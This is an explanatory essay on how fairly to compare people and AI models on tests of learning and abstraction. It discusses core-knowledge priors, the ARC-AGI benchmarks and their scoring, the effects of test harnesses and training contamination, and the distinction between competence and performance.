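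The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the abilities, starting with those that Li and colleagues class as early. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models, and QVQ-72B is an open model from the Qwen team.

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 59 |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
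| Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 | 50 |
| Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

GPT-4o and o1 matched or beat people on tool use and intentions but were far behind on object permanence. Larger models generally did better on the late abilities, but size helped much less with most of the early ones, and larger models were worse at seeing from another's viewpoint. Models trained to reason at length had no clear advantage on 10 of the 12 abilities. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

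Not every model tested fits the pattern. QVQ-72B did well on viewpoint and badly on intentions, the opposite of GPT-4o. The labels "early" and "late" are also debatable. Li and colleagues based them on Piaget's stages of development, the last of which includes understanding intentions. Spelke would put at least a simple form of that understanding in the first months of life. On her account, GPT-4o did well on one kind of core knowledge and badly on another.

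Some questions also require more than the knowledge they are meant to test. A model with the knowledge that the ball still exists could fail to track the cups. In another part of the study, giving models a short description of the relevant concept raised their accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the description helped the models retrieve knowledge they already had. If so, the original scores partly reflected a failure to use that knowledge.

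To find out whether correct answers came from understanding, the researchers altered 45 of the questions, keeping the wording but reversing the right answer. Suppose a picture shows a bridge that looks narrower in the distance, and the question is whether it really narrows. A model may say no because it has seen many such pictures. If the altered picture shows a bridge that really narrows, the same habit gives the wrong answer.

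Most models scored above chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on the two. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they relied on familiar patterns. Others did the reverse, probably because the alteration happened to make their mistaken answers correct.

If someone can explain how a pulley works, we can safely assume they know that hidden objects still exist, because people learn that first. The same assumption would have been unsafe for many of these models, so evaluators need to test for knowledge priors directly rather than infer them from a model's success on harder tasks.

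## The ARC tests, which assume the same priors for people and machines

Alongside his formula, Chollet published a more practical test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its tasks are meant to require only knowledge that all test-takers already have. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, now runs the test as ARC-AGI-1, along with two successors. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the Foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

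### A grid puzzle and the priors it needs

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first pair's input grid has two gray outlines on a black background, a large closed one and a small one with a gap. The output grid is the same except that yellow fills the large outline. The rule could be to fill the largest outline or to fill every closed one. In the second pair, the small outline is closed, the large one has a gap, and yellow fills the small one, so the rule can't be to fill the largest. The test grid has three outlines, two of them closed, and the right answer fills both.

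To find this rule, a solver has to see touching gray cells as one object, treat the black cells as empty background, and tell the inside of a shape from the outside. These priors belong to the object and geometry categories on Chollet's list. Other puzzles involve number, or shapes that seem to pursue a goal. Adults are also familiar with puzzles in which one hidden rule explains every example, and that familiarity isn't on the list.

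Each puzzle has its own rule, and the Foundation hides the puzzles it uses for official scores, so a solver can't simply memorize the answers.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the Foundation's paper on the third test, reports that the program that won the first public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search. Its developer supplied a library of simple operations on grids, and the computer tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its matching output. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore came from the developer, through the library.

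Language models did worse for years. Their scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Two methods then raised scores. The first was test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before answering. It raised the best contest score to 53.5% in 2024. The second was training models to reason at length. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but that the score came from 100 separate, hidden puzzles.

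ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24%. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

These systems got their priors from different sources. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The developers gave it roughly the priors that Chollet's list allows. A language model may have those priors too, but it also has whatever else it retained from pretraining.

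### How practice on look-alike puzzles can buy a score

Hiding the test puzzles doesn't stop a developer from training on very similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple method in which a developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in ARC's style, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. This can produce millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, most will be close to puzzles the model has practiced.

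The result resembles Chollet's lookup table, except that the model stores ways of reasoning instead of answers. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a kind of rule it had not practiced.

The Foundation believes that this has happened to both tests with leading models, whether or not the developers intended it. Its published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation gave the model the grids as arrays of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC does display 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Someone who matched ARC's ten colors to the ten digits at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

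This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material and recognized the format, but much weaker evidence about how that affected its score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the color code from ordinary web pages, without any training on generated puzzles. The quotation also doesn't show how many puzzles the model would have failed without this exposure.

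Practicing on similar puzzles also doesn't guarantee success. The winners of the 2025 contest openly trained on generated puzzles and still solved only 24% of the hidden ones, though they used a small model and had to stay within the contest's computing limits. The Foundation concluded that hidden tasks must differ in kind from the public ones, and it designed its third test to meet that requirement.

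### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 short games. Twenty-five are public. The Foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few of their rules.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Models receive a short prompt that begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt only explains how to reply. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

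The designers could use only four kinds of prior:

- objects that persist, move and collide
- basic geometry and topology, such as symmetry, holes and insides
- basic physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing
- agents that act with intent

The ARC designers could not use letters, numerals, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore never contained the kind of cues that Dubey and colleagues had to hide by redrawing a game. The designers also kept the games' working titles secret and published only four-character codes, since a title might give away the goal.

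The list doesn't quite match the theory behind it. It includes gravity and momentum, which are not among the principles that Spelke and Kinzler attribute to infants' object system. It also leaves out number, which was on Chollet's 2019 list.

The games also had to differ from each other and from existing video games. The designers compared pairs of their own games by asking whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions took 400 lines each, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would mean that the games were too similar. This test applies the idea of algorithmic complexity in practice, because when two games share most of their logic, the second needs little extra code. Similarity to the thousands of existing video games is much harder to check this way.

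### Ten people per game

About ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing center in San Francisco. They had no training, saw each game once, and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they completed. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people independently finished every level. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, according to the paper.

The Foundation therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people, but not necessarily most, solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All 10 players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the public games are the easier ones.

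### Scoring by squared efficiency

The Foundation scores a player on each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the player took, then squaring the result. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%.

Because of the squaring, blind search earns almost no credit even when it eventually succeeds. The Foundation can also save money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human median, since the level could then earn no more than about 4%.

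A player who beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 counts three times as much. The score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the player finished.

Suppose a model plays a game with six levels. It matches the baseline on the first four, takes twice as many actions on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. The levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the model scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 54%. It would score 83% if the test counted only finished levels.

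The baseline was originally the second-best human score on each level. The Foundation changed it to the median after finding that one lucky early choice could decide the best scores. The median still excludes people who didn't finish the level, so on hard levels it reflects a few of the stronger players. In one public game, only two of 12 people finished the last level.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

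When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the hidden games, 0.5%. By December 2026 an OpenAI model had scored 100%, but that result depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and what is kept from earlier steps.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
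| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two conditions. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense a long history so that the model can keep using it.

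The second condition grew out of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens, even though some levels take people around 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

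This finding complicates an earlier diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the Foundation had studied 160 games played by two models that scored below 1% and traced the failures to three recurring errors. OpenAI's engineers saw similar confusion in Sol but concluded that much of it came from the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. People would probably also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after each move.

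### Which harnesses are fair

Chollet replied to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness is off limits if someone built it for the test or put knowledge of the test's format into it. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost. He admitted that this may create a parity problem between providers. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

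The distinction matters because a harness can carry its developers' knowledge into a test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few public games. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without it. The Foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, to show why it never counts public games in its official scores.

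More general harnesses fall in between. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Neither team changed the model's weights. But telling a model to form and test a theory gives it a learning strategy, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, so part of the credit for these scores belongs to the people who designed the procedure.

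The Provider Adapter contains no such advice about games. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) still objects to how people used Astra's 99.9%. Many reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score, from that same harness, is 62.7%. Constantin also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

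That last comparison shows how much memory matters, but the article's title goes too far. With similar memory settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones, so most of the difference must come from the models. Even within the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

Astra can also be compared with ordinary people instead of the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If that is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester even in the standard harness, since the hidden games are harder for people too.

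### What the action count measures

Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, because it thought a model would need far more exploration even in games it could solve. Brute-force methods did need far more exploration, but Astra did not.

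The number of actions is a reasonable measure of new experience, because a player who doesn't know a game's rules can learn them only by acting. The count therefore stands in for E (experience) in Chollet's formula, but it doesn't measure P (priors). The Foundation addresses priors only through the design of the games.

But the design rules only govern what a game contains, and players still bring their own knowledge to it. In one public game the player has three lives, an idea familiar to anyone who has played arcade games but unknown to an infant. When ARC Prize let Astra write code during a maze-like game, it wrote separate programs named for mazes, combat and patrols. No picture or word in the game supplied those categories, so Astra was drawing on outside knowledge, as an experienced human player might have done.

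This matters because practice before the test can replace actions during it. Suppose one player has never seen a game with patrolling guards and needs 40 actions to finish a level, while another has practiced on a thousand such games and needs 20. The second player gets the higher score, although it has had far more experience in total. Developers could generate look-alike games just as they can generate look-alike puzzles. Making the hidden games different from the public ones reduces the benefit, but by how much depends on how varied the generated games are.

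Human players bring decades of experience too. A heavily trained model needed fewer moves than educated adults in the same unfamiliar games, but this doesn't show which would learn more from the same starting knowledge.

The Foundation also doesn't count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model as actions, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one. People can plan ahead too, but the test gave them less reason to. They had about 20 minutes per game and a bonus for finishing games, not for saving moves, so trying a key was often more sensible than thinking about it first. Part of Astra's advantage in action count may therefore reflect the test conditions rather than a better ability to learn.

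Cost partly shows what the action count omits. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The two prices measure different things, since most of the human payment was for people's time.

### How the Foundation reads the result

ARC Prize calls Astra's efficiency "a material milestone" and accepts that the model has surpassed human parity by the test's measure. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and repeats its statement from the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

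A critic might suspect the ARC Prize Foundation of changing its standard for AGI as machines improve. When it published its human data, it wrote that we do not yet have AGI and called the data "the receipt". It treated the gap between people and machines as evidence against AGI, but it does not accept that closing the gap would show AGI has arrived.

The two positions are compatible. A system that can't do something ordinary people find easy lacks some human ability, while success on one test doesn't show how the system would do on others. However, failing a test shows that an ability is missing only if the test let the system use the abilities it had. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the early scores were partly a result of forced forgetting, so they were weaker evidence of a missing ability than they seemed.

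The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. These tasks may reveal another gap, but harder tasks won't by themselves separate a model's ability to learn from its prior knowledge.

A more direct approach is to limit what the learner has seen, and some researchers have done this with the older puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and the network solved 44% of the public evaluation set. Faisal mentions a somewhat similar result on ARC-AGI-2, where a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. Vakde can list every puzzle the network ever saw, which nobody could do for Astra or for a human adult. The network learned efficiently from this small, known amount of experience, but Vakde also says that every concept in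 the evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles.

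## What else a fair comparison must hold equal

Two test-takers with the same priors and experience can still get different scores because the test conditions suit one of them better. For example, a model may play a game badly because the software running the test discards its reasoning after every move. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it shows under particular test conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines rarely make this distinction.

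A system can fail a test of an ability it has. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone suggests that they drop toys because of poor motor control. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar case in dogs. An experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight and left the treat somewhere else. The dogs often searched in the wrong place, so researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and dogs have since passed other tests of the same ability.

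This problem also arises in language models, which process text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, which makes long sums harder. Voudouris and colleagues report that models add much better when the software splits long numbers into tokens from right to left.

The opposite error is to credit a system with an ability because it passed a test. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the classic example of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 judged the ability genuine, partly because Hans could answer when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading people's expressions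 to know when to stop tapping.

### Firestone's three proposals

Firestone's examples come mostly from image-recognition networks of the 2010s, so their method is more useful than what they imply about current AI.

One proposal is to give machines the same limits as humans. Changes too faint for people to see can make a network mislabel a picture, which some researchers took as evidence that networks process images very differently from people. But the human eye blurs fine detail that a network receives in full. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People shown the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

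Researchers can also put humans under the same constraints as machines. Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would volunteer that description, but the network can only output labels from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. This agreement is fairly weak, but it makes the network's answer look less bizarre.

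The remaining proposal is to match the task to each test-taker, even if that means using different materials. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses below a critical patch size. When experimenters tested networks on patches chosen using human results, the networks' accuracy fell gradually, which suggested a basic difference in how people and networks recognize images. When Funke and colleagues chose patches using the networks' own results, the networks showed the same sudden collapse as people.

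Fairer tests don't always remove the difference between people and machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone checks each of the three adjustments and finds that none would plausibly explain the gap, so he treats it as a real difference between people and those networks.

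### Nested grammar

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", a reader has to match "keys" with "are" and "man" with "holds", even though other nouns are closer to the verbs. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe Andrew Lampinen's reexamination of the comparison. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given the test sentences with no explanation. Lampinen gave the models a prompt containing a few examples, as a rough equivalent of the people's training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

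The examples probably explained the task to the models without teaching them grammar, because a few examples would hardly teach such a difficult pattern to a system that had no grasp of it. Even if the examples did teach some grammar, the people's training could have taught them something too. The original result is better evidence about the value of instructions than about a limit on what models can learn.

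Asking a model a question can understate its ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Hu and Frank, who asked models which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because a model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that experimenters often use attention checks to screen out careless human participants but rarely do anything comparable for models.

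### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group has studied whether models that solve ARC-style puzzles find the rules the designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked the models for both the answer grid and the rule in words. The human answers came from an earlier study of people recruited online.

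The researchers classified the stated rules as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits the examples but misses the concept. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the digit that stood for their color, and removing the first two. This fit the examples, but the digits were an arbitrary code and the answer was wrong. In another puzzle, about a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one whose color filled its area least densely. That rule would have given the right answer on all of the puzzle's test grids, though it has nothing to do with stacking.

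When the models received the grids as text and could run code, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct answers, while people did so for about 7% of theirs. The table shows each model's accuracy and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its answer was correct. The rule figures for text are calculated from the paper's breakdown.

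| Model | Input | Correct answers | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60% | 46% |
| o3 | Images | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 6% | 24% |

On text, o3 was about 20 points more accurate than Claude, but the two found the intended rule equally often. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they misjudged the grid's size or misplaced objects. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's ability to abstract on text and understated all three models' ability to do so on images.

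The comparison with people is less secure. People saw colored pictures, so they couldn't have used the digits as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people would use such a shortcut if they could. The earlier study collected no rules for people's wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule might also differ from how it found its answer, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases checked.

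In a preliminary experiment, the same team replaced the ten digits that stand for colors with symbols such as "?" and "&". The accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, averaged over two runs. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had become too closely fitted to the usual code. They may be right, but rows of punctuation might also be harder for a model to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which color would be a cleaner test, because it would remove the familiar code while keeping the same format.

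### Using one rule in five ways

Mitchell lists that paper and a second one among her group's work accepted for NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In the second, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, start from Chollet's idea of skill acquisition. A puzzle's examples are the experience, and the rule is the skill. Someone who has really learned the rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid, so the benchmark sets five further tasks:

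- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backward from an output grid to a possible input

The team tested five models on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and on 50 new puzzles of its own. The table shows how often each model gave the usual ARC answer and how often it passed all five further tasks.

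| Model | Usual answer, public puzzles | All five tasks, public puzzles | Usual answer, new puzzles | All five tasks, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Kimi had the lowest score on the usual test but matched Claude on the five tasks, so the usual score misses something. It is harder to tell how much of the drop reflects a poor grasp of the rules. Some of the drop is expected, because a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models did better than this calculation would predict from their scores on the separate tasks, but passing all five is still a demanding standard. Nobody knows how many people would meet it, since the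 team ran no formal human study and many people can't write programs.

The models also started every task in a fresh conversation. A person who had worked out a rule would remember it, but a model had to find it again each time, and sometimes it probably didn't. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Most of the failures on those puzzles could therefore come from ordinary inconsistency and not from a rule that the model could use in only one way. Inconsistency is still a weakness, but more memory or reasoning time might reduce it. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and turning off Claude's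 reasoning cut its score on the five tasks from 38% to 22%.

The low scores on the new puzzles also have more than one possible cause. Models had probably trained on the public puzzles, and the team estimates that the new ones are harder.

### Solutions that differ from people's

Calling a rule "unintended" can lead to a different mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. This is the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They judge competence by how widely the method works. A model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method, but a table of memorized sums would not count as knowing how to add.

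By that standard, Gemini's rule about color digits is poor, because renumbering the colors would break it. Some of the other unintended rules are harder to dismiss. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini erased magenta cells that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Checking for a path to the edge is a good way to define "outside" on any grid, though Beger and colleagues treat it as a substitute for the concept of containment. The rule does fail on thick shapes, where it would erase only the outer layer. An evaluator could find that out by testing one, without asking whether the rule sounds human.

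Voudouris and colleagues also want researchers to test alternative explanations before they conclude that a machine has or lacks an ability. They warn that tests designed for people can miss abilities in systems built differently, and that the unfamiliar methods such systems use can be brittle. For example, image networks that relied on superficial features such as texture performed as well as people on ordinary photographs but failed after changes people couldn't see.

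Deciding which demands of a test are incidental can be difficult. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet and told the solvers the new order. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a code tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. If it is right, models should do well again when they can run code, but an evaluator must check that the code does only the counting and that the model still finds the analogy.

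### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell set out six principles for evaluating AI in *AI Magazine* in 2026, having presented them at NeurIPS the year before. Her advice to researchers, in brief:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other systems. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
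3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Consider whether performance reflects competence.
6. Analyze errors, and welcome negative results.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. Her example begins with a 2007 study in which infants as young as six months watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all of them then reached for the helper. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, infants chose the two puppets equally often. The original study's first author disputed this in 2015, but in 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. A test designer who had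 listed a preference for helpers as a human prior after the 2007 study would now have good reason to remove it.

### A checklist for reading comparisons

Human performance needs as much scrutiny as machine performance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. The average person scored only 64% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, for instance. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) likewise argue that accurate claims about an algorithm require rigorous comparison with people on the same task.

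Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Priors: What did each side know beforehand, and did the test's pictures or labels let only one side use that knowledge? Redrawing a game's artwork was enough to slow people down.
- Practice: How many similar tasks had each side seen, including during a model's training?
- Instructions: Did both sides get the same explanation, examples and feedback?
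- Format: Could each side easily read the questions and give answers in the required form? Claude Sonnet 4's ConceptARC score on text, without code tools, rises from 60% to 73% if one accepts correct grids in the wrong format.
- Memory and tools: Could each side remember earlier steps, take notes or run code? The choice of harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.
- Human participants: Who were they, how hard did they try, and does the human figure describe the average person, the best one, or only those who finished?
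- Scoring: Did both sides get the same number of attempts, and does the score count only correct answers or also the effort and method behind them?

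## What "out of distribution" means for a pretrained model

The checklist's question about practice is the hardest to answer for a model trained on much of the web. Researchers often try to answer it by testing the model "out of distribution", on cases from a different source than its training data. But a pretrained model may have learned from several datasets, and the same test can be out of distribution for one and in distribution for another.

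### Changes in the inputs and changes in the rule

In statistics, a distribution assigns probabilities to possible cases. Here a case is an input x together with its right answer y. A distribution shift occurs when training and test cases come from different distributions:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y)

Classical mathematical theories of learning assume no distribution shift. Ilievski and colleagues note that these theories barely cover learning under shift, and that no guarantees exist for it in general.

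The probability of a case has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the rule that connects inputs to answers. Either can change. A test that replaces photographs of dogs with drawings changes the inputs, but "dog" is still the right label. A test of arithmetic in base 9 changes the rule. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the second digit from the right counts nines, so 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six. Their sum is eighty-one, or nine nines, which is written as 100 in base 9.

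A learner that found the right rule can keep using it when only the inputs change, but even a perfect learner will fail if the rule changes without warning, because the answers it learned are no longer correct. Tests that change the rule therefore state the change in the prompt. But once a prompt includes "in base 9", those words are part of the input, and the correct answer to the whole prompt has not changed. The new rule is then an uncommon case of a more general one, addition in any base.

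*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu et al., 2023) separates changes in input from changes in conditions by writing a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the conditions, such as the base used for addition. Changing x tests whether a model can do another sum in the same base, while changing w tests whether it learned addition or only addition in base 10.

### Which training data the claim refers to

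Suppose a company takes a language model pretrained on the web and fine-tunes it (trains it further for one job) to sort English complaint letters. The model then also sorts Spanish letters correctly. Spanish is out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but not relative to the pretraining data, which contain plenty of Spanish. If the company chose this model because some of its customers write in Spanish, the success isn't developer-aware generalization either.

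So a claim that a model generalized out of distribution is incomplete unless it specifies which data the test is being compared with. By comparing the test with the fine-tuning data, the company learns that the narrow training carried over to another language, which may be all it wants to know. Comparing the test with the pretraining data helps show how far the model can go beyond what it has read. Predicting how the model will cope with something nobody prepared it for would require comparing the test with everything its developers knew. Chollet's formula involves a similar choice about when to start counting experience.

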